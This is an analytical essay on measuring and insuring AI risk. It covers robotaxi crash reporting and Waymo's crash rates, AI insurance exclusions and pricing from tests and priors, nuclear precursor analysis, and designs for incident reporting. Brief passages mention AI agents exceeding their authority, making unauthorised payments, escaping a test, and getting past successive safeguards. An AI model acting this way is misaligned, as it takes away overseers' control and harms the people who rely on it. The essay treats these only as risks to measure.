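Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies it names to report crashes under its Standing General Order. The order applied to 106 companies in May 2026 and covers two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, can do all the driving, at least under certain conditions. Level 2 driver-assistance systems steer and control speed, but a human driver has to pay attention throughout. A company may have to report a crash on a public road if the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

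NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed away. Companies must report these systems' less serious crashes by the 15th of the next month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or crashed alone. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

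The $1,000 threshold took effect in June 2025. Before then, a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park counted as a crash, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, a research institute funded by US car insurers. A fall in the total after June 2025 may therefore reflect only the new threshold. The same amendment ended the requirement to file a report for months with nothing to report, so analysts can no longer tell a month without crashes from a missing report.

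Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three fields: the version of the system, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. An insurer would probably miss the version and the narrative most, since the version helps to show whether the product has changed and the narrative helps to show who was at fault.

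### Why companies' counts are not comparable

In May 2026, NHTSA declined to add mileage reporting to the order. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as a tool for early warning of defects, not for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and notes that the agency can ask for mileage when it investigates a company.

For Level 2 systems, the share of crashes that are reported also differs between manufacturers. Robotaxi operators run their own fleets and have detailed sensor data, but most Level 2 cars belong to customers, and only some send crash data to the manufacturer. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a manufacturer with better data may report more crashes simply because it hears about more of them. According to Consumer Reports, Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of another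 in Philadelphia a month later when NTSB investigators called. The NTSB has recommended that new Level 2 cars automatically notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes.

Suppose two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes in a year. The first gets data from its cars and learns of 95, while the second relies on complaints and lawsuits and learns of 30. The first looks about three times as dangerous. But if the first manufacturer's customers drove twice as many miles with the automated system on, its crash rate is half the second's.

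Companies also fill in the same form differently. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reduced 3,773 filings on automated driving to 2,450 distinct crashes. When a car has no driver on board, Waymo enters "none" in the driver field, whereas its former competitor Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who filtered for "none" from 2021 to 2024 would get 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined.

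Tow-aways are also an inconsistent measure of damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, against 159 in which only the other party's vehicle did, although the automated vehicle was more often stationary when hit. Operators apparently tow any car that cannot resume driving by itself, however light the damage, so a tow is a less reliable sign of serious damage for a robotaxi than for a human-driven car.

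### Waymo's crashes per mile

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Crashes that involved | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
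| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are approximate and account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not for any error in the human benchmark.

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then adjusts for where its cars drive within each county. Suppose humans have six crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and do 10% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.4. A robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving in the centre should be compared with 5.2 (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2). If the fleet has three crashes per million miles, its crash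 rate is 25% above the human benchmark before the adjustment and 42% below it afterwards.

Waymo's crash rate is based on the number of its own vehicles in crashes, so the human benchmark must count vehicles too. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. If the benchmark were crashes per mile instead, a fleet that drives exactly as well as humans would look almost 80% worse.

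### Objections to the comparison

Waymo researchers developed much of this method and published it in peer-reviewed journals. Anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis, but outsiders still have to trust Waymo's mileage figures. IIHS did its own study of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and also found a large reduction. Its researchers read the crash reports, kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found a Waymo crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. Only 64 crashes met that standard, so the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between roughly 59% and 75%. IIHS is not completely independent of Waymo, which lists it as a research partner and supplied the mileage.

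Deciding which crashes a person would have reported takes judgement. IIHS counted 22% of the crashes it reviewed. Jang had a language model apply written rules to a similar set, and it counted 27%. If the count of Waymo's driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, the 68% reduction would become about 60%. The results also vary by place and severity. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The larger reduction may not apply to an insurer that mostly pays for minor vehicle damage.

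Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to police, and raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to account for them. Without this adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those two comparisons slightly unfavourable to it.

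The choice of roads is a stronger objection. The results do not cover freeways or snow, and Waymo lacks the traffic data to adjust for time of day. The results are good evidence about city streets in warm places, but much weaker evidence about places with snowy winters, such as Boston.

Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Jang found no passengers in 52% of driverless crashes and estimates that this explains about 42% of the gap in how often crashes cause injuries. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone, inside or outside its car, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, fell about as much as injuries did. This is a good reply to the claim that empty cars explain the whole result. Fewer injuries in empty cars still save an insurer money, as long as the cars keep driving empty as often.

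Some harm never appears in crash data. For example, a robotaxi could contribute to a death by delaying an ambulance, even without a collision. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA saw a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles.

### From crashes to a premium

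Most reported robotaxi crashes do not lead to a liability claim against the operator. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) counts 648 Waymo crash reports over an estimated 116 million miles from June 2025 to April 2026, or 5.6 per million miles. In an earlier period, there were about 0.43 liability claims per million miles. An insurer that treated every report as a claim would overestimate claim frequency by a factor of about 13. One reason for the gap is that other drivers often cause the crash. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle.

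The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's third-party claims with those of human drivers in the same areas in two studies. The first, which was peer-reviewed, covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. The second covered 25.3 million miles and found nine property damage claims and two injury claims, reductions of 88% and 92%. Compared with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Because the counts are so small, the uncertainty intervals around the 88% and 92% are wide, at roughly 77% to 95% and 71% to 99%.

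These figures are enough for a rough price. Assume, purely for illustration, that a property claim costs $5,000 and an injury claim $30,000. The expected loss per million miles is then

(9 / 25.3) × $5,000 + (2 / 25.3) × $30,000 ≈ $4,150

The injury claims contribute about $2,400 of this, but because there are only two, the true figure could be between about $300 and $8,600. An insurer can use the cost per claim from ordinary car insurance, though lawsuits against a technology company may cost more than lawsuits against a driver. Liability is also unsettled. Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026) raises the possibility that responsibility for accidents will shift from drivers to fleet managers or manufacturers.

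Pricing a single city is harder. Jang uses a form of credibility in which the weight on a city's own record depends on its miles:

Z = miles / (miles + K)

K is larger when a city's crash rate is noisy and smaller when cities really differ. In these data it is about 56 million miles, so a city needs that much driving before its own record gets half the weight. Austin, with an estimated 7.3 million miles, gets 11.5%. Its own rate of 10.15 crashes per million miles therefore shrinks most of the way to the overall rate of 5.59:

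0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59 ≈ 6.1

Austin's high crash rate may result from an underestimate of the miles driven there. Jang divided the miles between cities according to their shares of all Waymo's driving up to the end of 2025, when Austin's total was about 10.8 million miles. By June 2026 it was 21.1 million. Since Waymo added about 10 million miles in Austin in those six months, it probably drove more than the 7.3 million Jang estimated for the eleven months of the study, which would make the crash rate lower.

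For cities where Waymo has no record, the estimates are too uncertain to base a price on. Jang's 95% interval for Miami runs from 0.05 to 11 crashes per million miles. The central estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver are between 0.7 and 1.2, far below the lowest rate among the four cities with a record (2.9), apparently because they leave out the effect of the software version in use. Software updates complicate any such estimate because each one can change the risk, and the public data barely distinguish between versions.

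### How many miles without a death

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths. By the rule of three, the distance it would have to drive without a death is 3 divided by the human death rate per mile. US drivers have recently had roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives

miles needed = 3 / (1.2 / 100 million) = 250 million

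Waymo has passed that distance, but not without a death. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault, and each death raises the number of miles needed:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed if humans have 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed if humans have 0.6 |
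|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million | 500 million |
| 1 | 395 million | 790 million |
| 2 | 525 million | 1.05 billion |

The last column matters because the national average includes fast rural roads, and the rate on city streets may be lower. A much safer system could also fail the test by bad luck, since even with a death rate 80% below the national average, it would have a 55% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death. If a software update changes the system's risk substantially, miles driven before the update are weaker evidence of its current risk.

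### What carries over to other AI systems

AI agents have the most in common with robotaxis. Their developers can log every run, much as Waymo logs miles, and an unauthorised payment or a deleted database leaves a record and has a cost. But tasks vary more than miles, so an insurer would need something like Waymo's adjustment for location, with separate error rates for refunds, bookkeeping and software changes. Few employers record how often their staff make mistakes at each of these tasks. Many agent failures also trigger nothing like an airbag sensor, which is why Anthropic took months to find its visa applications.

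Chatbot companies can count conversations but usually cannot see the harm their chatbots cause. Someone who follows bad medical advice may never tell the company, and a doctor may not learn that a chatbot was involved. It is also unclear whether to compare the chatbot with a doctor, a search engine or no advice at all.

Exposure is simple to measure for hiring systems, since an employer knows how many applications its software screened. Past decisions by human recruiters can provide a benchmark, though a biased one. A single unfair rejection looks like any other rejection, so an analyst has to compare outcomes across many similar applicants. Losses are also less independent than those from most car crashes, because one biased model can reject thousands of people before anyone notices. Robotaxis have a milder version of this problem. A faulty update can reach a whole fleet at once, and it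 is hard to estimate the cost of that from 271 million miles of driving in which crashes were mostly separate.

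## Pricing and forecasting without a loss history

Few AI systems have a record of miles and claims like Waymo's, but insurers carry a lot of AI risk, mostly under policies they wrote and priced without AI in mind. Insurers that want to price this risk deliberately need a substitute for past claims, as do forecasters who want to estimate how often AI will cause serious harm.

### How AI risk is insured in late 2026

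A business whose AI causes damage will usually claim on a policy it already has, such as cyber, professional liability or commercial general liability (CGL), which covers injury and damage to others. If the policy doesn't mention AI, it may well cover the loss. Trout and colleagues estimate that such "silent" cover made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. No insurer set a price for this cover, and claims are spread over several kinds of policy, so insurers can't easily tell how much AI costs them.

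Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their cover. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that most US commercial general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes one of them, form CG 40 47, which removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. ISO defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses. The wording is open to dispute. If an engineer used a chatbot for one calculation in the design of a ladder, and the ladder collapses and injures someone, a court may have to decide whether the injury arose out of generative AI.

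More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (CSIS, 2026). By April, state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. But insurers may not put an approved exclusion in every policy. In September, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). A lawyer quoted by Insurance News expects the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication of how widely insurers use the ISO forms.

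A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI risks. Munich Re has sold it since 2018 and pays out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level or its outputs are discriminatory. Three newer firms sell AI liability policies through Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market. Armilla draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, while Testudo uses records of AI lawsuits. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) tests a system with thousands of simulated attacks, certifies it and then sells insurance for it.

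From 1 January 2027, the cyber insurance firm Cowbell will offer a policy for businesses that use AI agents. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that an "AI Incident" triggers the cover. Such incidents include an AI tool exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, exposing data or producing inaccurate output. They also include manipulation by an attacker. The federal definition of a control incident excludes such manipulation, so even a complete federal count would omit some events that Cowbell has to pay for.

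Dedicated AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. CSIS contrasts this with the $1.5 billion settlement that Anthropic agreed to pay from its own funds. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total. Nobody seems to have published total premiums for the market, but Joerg Proeve, a consultant to insurers, calls them "immaterial" in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. Most technology companies buy ordinary professional cover with an AI clause added instead of a dedicated policy. Insurers price this cover on revenue, headcount, sector and past claims, without assessing the AI.

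### Test scores in place of claims

AIUC and Armilla have few claims to work with, so they test the customer's system. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for AIUC, explain how insurers could use test results in setting a premium. In performance evaluations, testers run the system on simulations of its real work and count the failures, which gives a failure rate. In red teaming, testers attack the system to see how bad a failure can get, for example by finding the most sensitive data they can extract.

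Unlike claims data, tests measure the version of a system in use now. They can also show that one of two systems built on the same model has much better safeguards, a difference an industry average would hide.

An insurer can't predict claims from a test's failure rate alone. Suppose an agent fails once in 1,000 test tasks, and a customer will run two million tasks a year. If the test resembles the customer's work, the insurer should expect 2,000 failures a year. That means two claims a year if one failure in 1,000 leads to a claim, but only one claim every five years if one in 10,000 does. The test doesn't measure how often failures lead to claims. Even for robotaxis, where companies report actual crashes, there were about 13 times as many reports as liability claims.

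Proeve argues more generally that an underwriter needs evidence that an evaluation score correlates with loss frequency, corresponds to an expected severity, and works across a whole portfolio. He has seen no public demonstration of this. A score also changes with the test set, the evaluator and the model version, and when the evaluator is also the insurer, the score is no longer independent evidence. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re similarly concluded in June 2026 that current evaluation methods are "not fit" for underwriting. Its head of cyber security, Pocock, thinks good model evaluation will be essential for AI insurance but that benchmarking has to improve a lot first.

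Trout and colleagues concede that benchmarks, the standard tests that compare models, are too blunt to price a particular system, so they want tests tailored to each customer. They also point to insurers who price on inspections. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security. As for independence, an insurer, unlike an ordinary auditor, pays the resulting claims if it trusts a bad score.

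This is a fair defence of testing in general, but the evidence is still missing. Property insurers can rely on ISO's ratings of local fire services because they can check the ratings against a long record of fires. The financial incentive is also weaker than it looks while policy limits are low and claims are rare, since an insurer could use a useless score for years before losing much money.

To show that test scores predict claims, an insurer would have to record the scores before selling policies and compare them with later claims. If it divided customers into two groups with equal exposure, and the group with worse scores really had twice as many claims, it would need about 70 claims in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If one customer in 100 makes a claim each year, that would take about 7,000 policy-years. The insurer would then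 have to show that the scores still predict claims after model updates, and that customers haven't learned to pass the test without becoming safer.

### Updating a prior

An insurer can start with a guess and correct it as claims arrive. In Bayesian statistics, the guess is called a prior, and it needs a weight as well as a value. A convenient way to set both is to treat the prior as imaginary past experience:

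estimated frequency = (prior claims + observed claims) / (prior exposure + observed exposure)

Suppose insurer A expects two claims per 100 policies per year and gives this guess the weight of 100 policy-years. Its prior is then two claims in 100 policy-years. It sells 300 one-year policies and receives three claims, so its new estimate is (2 + 3) / (100 + 300), or 1.25 claims per 100 policies. Insurer B gives its prior the same weight but expects ten claims per 100 policies. Their estimates would develop as follows:

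| Experience so far | A's estimate per 100 policies | B's estimate per 100 policies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 policy-years, no claims | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| 300 policy-years, 3 claims | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 3,000 policy-years, 30 claims | 1.0 | 1.3 |

With 300 policy-years of its own data and a prior equivalent to 100 policy-years, A gives its own record a weight of 75%. Jang used the same kind of weighting for robotaxi crashes in different cities.

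The method lets an insurer set a price on the first day, and enough claims data eventually outweighs a bad prior. The early rows of the table matter more for AI, though. After 50 policy-years without a claim, both insurers have cut their estimates by a third, but one estimate is still five times the other. Even after 300 policy-years, insurer A's 90% interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.3 claims per 100 policies.

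A prior deserves trust if it comes from a comparable risk and if earlier predictions made the same way were right. Claims against human professionals might provide one for an AI agent that gives financial advice, if evidence shows that the two make mistakes at similar rates. An insurer should publish or at least record its prior before it sees the claims, and check how much the premium changes under other reasonable priors. The calculation above assumes that claims are independent. If all three came from one faulty update, the insurer learns much less from them about the ordinary claim rate.

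### Expert judgement

Underwriters currently set much of the price of AI cover by judgement. Most who assess AI at all ask how a company governs it, such as who approves a new system and when a person has to check its work. Cyber insurers relied on similar questionnaires for years. According to Proeve, about half of the applicants who claimed to use multi-factor authentication, a stronger form of login, hadn't set it up properly.

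Underwriters may also be too confident. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The comparison is weak evidence, because "adequate" is a lower bar than "mature" and underwriters may have picked the better customers.

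Agreement between insurers on a price offers little reassurance that it is right. Sandra Nawar explains in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Actuarial Review May/June 2026* (2026) that, under a practice developed at Lloyd's in the 17th century, a lead underwriter sets a rate and others follow. The lead underwriters at Lloyd's could study past losses, but without that record, ten insurers that charge the same price may all be relying on one person's guess.

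Experts can earn trust by making forecasts and recording how they turn out. Events that they consider 10% likely should happen about one time in ten. An insurer could check this within a year or two for common events, such as customers reporting unauthorised payments, but not for disasters. If one expert puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000 and another puts it at one in 100,000, ten years will very probably pass without one, whichever expert is right.

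### Does AI change too fast for loss data?

Trout and colleagues argue that the usual approach to a new kind of insurance, starting with low limits and raising them as claims data improve, won't work for AI agents. The length of the tasks that agents can complete without human help doubles roughly every four months, and new uses and vulnerabilities appear about as quickly. By the time an insurer has enough claims, its customers will be running different systems. Trout and colleagues conclude that insurers should rely more on tests, and that a private store of loss data will soon lose its commercial value.

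AIUC would benefit if insurers accepted this argument, because it sells testing and lacks a long claims history. The other contributors include people from established insurers and brokers, such as QBE, Generali and Aon, although not all of them endorse every point.

Actuaries already have ways to deal with change, such as giving older data less weight. Suppose each claim and each unit of exposure counts for half as much after four months, a quarter after eight months, and so on. However long the insurer waits, its record will never count for more than about half a year of fresh data. To keep the equivalent of 1,082 claims, the usual standard for full credibility, it would need about 2,250 new claims a year. If the data took two years to lose half their weight, it would need 375 a year.

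Fast change reduces the value of loss data without making them useless, and the reduction depends on how fast they go out of date. The four-month doubling time is for a capability, and nothing shows that loss frequency changes at the same pace. Trout and colleagues' own ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80% in two years, halving roughly every ten months. If that figure is right, an actuary who used a year-old rate without adjustment would overestimate frequency by a factor of about 2.2. Actuaries routinely adjust for trends like this, but they need some confidence that the trend will continue, and three annual data points don't give much.

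Credibility theory works less well when risk changes suddenly. A new model can give agents abilities that no earlier model had, as Anthropic's Mythos did in April 2026 in finding and exploiting software flaws. No weighting scheme chosen in advance would have allowed for that. Testing the new model can at least reveal the change before claims arrive.

The usefulness of past loss data also depends on the type of loss. A customer may notice an unauthorised payment within days, and a large fleet of agents can complete millions of tasks in a month, so an insurer could learn the frequency of such losses while the system is still in use. A lawsuit over bad medical advice may take years to settle, and by then the chatbot that gave the advice will probably be gone. Trout and colleagues' argument is much more convincing for the frequency of liability claims than for frequent operational losses. It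 is weakest for severity, since the cost of a leaked customer file doesn't change every four months. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to build a shared incident database, which would make little sense if loss data were worthless.

### When one model fails many customers

Accumulation risk remains even with fresh data and a good prior. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of deployments. Elsewhere they describe this figure as a share of the market in which businesses buy access to models, so a particular insurer's customers could be more or less concentrated among these providers.

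Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers with limits of $1 million each, and each of the three providers supplies 270 of them. In a typical year, unrelated failures produce ten claims for the full limit, totaling $10 million. Suppose also that each provider has a 2% chance per year of a fault that leads half of its customers to claim for the full limit. One such fault would cost the insurer $135 million. The risk of these faults adds only about $8 million to the average annual loss, but in roughly one year in 17 the insurer would have to pay well over ten times its usual claims.

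The damage could be smaller because providers run several families of models that fail in different ways and, as Trout and colleagues note, most application developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup works well in an outage, when everyone can see that the model is down, but it does little against a fault that produces plausible wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch. Some causes also affect all providers at once, such as a court ruling that widens liability or a weakness in a protocol that nearly all agents use.

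For now, insurers keep limits low and exclude failures of the underlying model, which leaves customers without cover for an event that many of them can't control. The exclusion is also hard to apply, because someone has to establish whether a loss came from the model or from the way the customer set it up. James Li, an actuary writing in the same Casualty Actuarial Society magazine, points out that agents leave a thin audit trail and don't always behave the same way twice.

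Property insurers faced a version of this problem with hurricanes. After Hurricane Andrew showed in 1992 that simple historical data were not enough, they turned to catastrophe models. These models simulate thousands of possible storms, each with a probability, estimate the damage to every insured building, and apply the policy terms to calculate the insurer's total loss from each storm. The insurer can then estimate the loss it should expect to exceed once in 100 or 250 years. Nawar notes that Hurricane Katrina in 2005 exposed weaknesses in how the models handled flooding and the surge in demand for repairs after a disaster.

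An AI version would replace the storms with events such as a three-day outage, a faulty update or a malicious instruction that spreads from agent to agent. The insurer would need to know which customers depend on which model, what share of them would suffer a loss and how much each policy would pay. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks even which customers depend on which model. Estimating how likely each event is would be a bigger problem. Hurricane modellers can use the physics of storms and more than a century of weather records, while AI modellers would mostly have to ask experts.

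An insurer can still use a scenario without knowing its probability. If a faulty update at one provider would cost the insurer more than its capital, it should sell fewer policies or lower the limits, whether the chance is 1% or 3%. Before relying on a scenario model for pricing, the insurer should test it on smaller events that have already happened. It could give the model only the data available before a real outage and compare the predicted claims with the actual ones.

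Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover for AI catastrophes that cause more than about $50 billion in losses. They suggest an arrangement like the one for US nuclear power, where insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the industry collectively covers about $13 billion, and the government backstops the rest. A government that takes on this risk would still want some idea of how likely such a catastrophe is.

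### Near misses in nuclear power

Nuclear engineers can use near misses to estimate the frequency of very rare disasters. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. They realised their mistake in time. Eighteen months later, a similar sequence of events at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted part of the reactor's core.

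Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed such near misses, which it calls precursors. For each one, engineers estimate how likely the reactor's remaining defences were to fail too. Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling. The backup pump fails to start one time in 50, and operators can't restore cooling in time in one in ten of those cases. The conditional probability of core damage is then 1/50 × 1/10, or one in 500.

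The analyst adds up these probabilities and divides by the exposure:

core damage frequency ≈ sum of conditional probabilities / reactor-years

Here is an invented record for 100 reactors over five years, or 500 reactor-years:

| Precursor | Number | Conditional probability of core damage, each | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief fault in one safety system | 20 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 |
| Loss of outside power | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0005 |
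| Loss of normal cooling | 1 | 1 in 500 | 0.0020 |
| Total | 26 | | 0.0027 |

Dividing 0.0027 by 500 gives about one core-damage accident per 185,000 reactor-years. An analyst who knew only that no accident had occurred could use the rule of three and conclude that the rate might be as high as one per 167 reactor-years. Most of the apparent improvement from using precursors comes from the engineers' model of how accidents develop. One event contributes about three quarters of the total, so an error in its probability would change the estimate almost in proportion.

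AI has near misses to analyse, such as the Hugging Face breach, but it lacks nearly everything else the method needs. A reactor-year is a natural unit of exposure, but a year of running an AI model is not, because it could involve ten tasks or ten billion. Nuclear operators also have to report even minor safety events, and inspectors work at their plants. AI companies largely choose which near misses to disclose, and any they leave out would make the estimate too low.

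The biggest gap is the lack of an agreed model of how a lesser failure leads to a disaster. Nuclear engineers know what has to go wrong between a stuck valve and a melted core, and they have tested the pumps and valves many times. Nobody has a comparable list of steps between an AI agent's escape from a test and a catastrophe. One expert might think the Hugging Face breach had a one in 1,000 chance of ending in disaster, and another might say one in a billion. Adding up such estimates would produce a precise-looking total that depends mostly on who supplied the estimates.

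Even with an agreed list, multiplying the probabilities could understate the risk. The reactor calculation used a separate failure rate for each defence, but an AI agent capable enough to get past one safeguard is more likely to get past the next, and it may look for a way to do so.

The method could work sooner for narrower risks. An agent that tries to pay a forged million-dollar invoice may have to get past a spending limit, a human approver and the bank's checks. A company could send fake invoices through the whole process, measure how often each check fails and see whether the same invoices tend to get past several checks. An insurer could then use the attempts that one of the checks stopped, which are much more common than large losses, to estimate the chance of a large loss.

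## Design choices that would make AI incident reports usable

Insurers rely on test scores, priors and scenarios because incident reports lack data on exposure, loss amounts and the share of incidents that get reported. Governments and insurers could fill most of these gaps by changing what companies file. The main reform proposals focus on getting companies to report more incidents and mostly omit regular usage counts, which are probably the easiest fix.

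### Usage returns from every provider

A regulator could require every provider to file a short quarterly return stating how much customers used each system and how many incidents occurred, even if the number is zero. Suppose four of the 20 providers covered by a law ran 30 million tasks and reported 12 incidents, while the other 16 ran 90 million tasks and filed no reports. If the 16 really had no incidents, the overall rate is 0.1 per million tasks. If they had incidents but didn't report them, the only usable rate is 0.4 per million, from the four that reported. A return of zero doesn't prove that no incidents occurred, but unlike silence, it is a false statement if the company knew of any.

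Without such returns, growth in AI usage is hard to estimate. Trout and colleagues' index showed usage growing anywhere from 15-fold to 34-fold between 2023 and 2025, depending on which of its five data series they left out. They also want insurers to track customers' AI usage through the model providers, which would help with pricing but cover only insured customers.

Returns should cost little for companies that bill by usage, since they already meter it. Companies would probably object that quarterly usage figures are valuable to competitors. A regulator could address this by publishing only totals for the whole sector and giving company figures to approved analysts. It should not group the figures into broad bands the way NASA did with its pilot survey.

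Choosing the unit is harder. Tokens are easy to count, but their number depends on how long a model reasons. Completed tasks are closer to what an insurer wants, but a task can range from one email to a week of programming. The return should therefore include at least two measures, split by type of work. Providers of open models can't count usage on other people's machines, so regulators would have to ask deployers for those figures.

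### Audits and surveys

When incidents leave clear traces, researchers can measure what share of them gets reported. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most of these reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute.

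An auditor could draw a random sample of AI incidents from companies' logs and complaint files and check whether each one appears in the regulator's records. If 30 of 50 do, the reporting share is about 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. This estimate covers only incidents that the companies recorded, and many are never recorded. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. A survey of deployers would find incidents that providers never heard about, as long as the interviewers question implausible answers, which NASA's interviewers failed to do.

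Audits would let outsiders see customers' data. Auditors can work on company premises and use data with names removed, but Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers have recovered sensitive information from such data. Regulators would also need to limit who sees the files.

### Estimating the total from two lists

An analyst can also estimate the number of missing incidents from the overlap between two lists. Ecologists count animals this way, by marking some and checking how many of a later catch carry the mark. Suppose the press has covered 120 incidents and a regulator has 80 on file, with 24 in both lists. The press covered 24 of the regulator's 80, or 30%. If it also covered 30% of all incidents, its 120 imply a total of 400:

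total = (first list × second list) / overlap = (120 × 80) / 24 = 400

The lists contain 176 different incidents (120 + 80 − 24), so 224 of the estimated 400 are on neither. The regulator's reporting share is 80 out of 400, or 20%. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small counts, gives a total of 391, with a 95% interval from roughly 280 to 500.

That interval allows only for chance. The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other, and prominent incidents usually violate this. Here is an example in which the true total is 400 and the lists are as long as before:

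| Type of incident | True number | In the press | In the regulator's files | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 100 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Obscure | 300 | 60 | 30 | 6 |
| Total | 400 | 120 | 80 | 36 |

The formula now gives (120 × 80) / 36, or 267, a third below the true number. The prominent incidents increase the overlap and make both lists look more complete than they are. An analyst who can tell the groups apart can apply the formula to each group and get 100 and 300. In practice, prominence is a matter of degree, so some of the error would remain.

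The same problem means that the original estimate of 400 could be far too low. If the press was twice as likely to cover an incident in the regulator's files as one outside them, it covered 30% of the 80 in the files but only 15% of the rest. The 96 incidents that only the press found would then be 15% of the 640 outside the files, for a total of 720.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method on a related problem, estimating how many AI agent actions were missing from activity logs. Two of the logs tended to fail in the same outages. Across 277 test runs, an average of about 56 actions per run were missing from both logs, and the two-list estimate accounted for fewer than two of them. The estimate still looked precise, because its typical 95% interval was less than four actions wide. When Theodoro added a record of what the agents had changed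 or sent, which those outages didn't affect, the interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs. Another 23 planned runs failed integrity checks. If the interval were counted as wrong in all of them, the success rate would fall from 97% to 90%.

The choice of lists therefore matters more than the formula. The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's monitor would be a poor pair, because Mengesha and colleagues think the two draw on many of the same sources. A regulator's confidential files and insurers' claims would be a better pair, although severe incidents are still more likely to appear in both.

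Analysts also have to recognise when the same incident appears in both lists. If they miss six of the 24 matches, the estimate rises from 400 to 533. A common incident ID would prevent most such errors, and a single entry point for reports could assign it. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each to the right agency.

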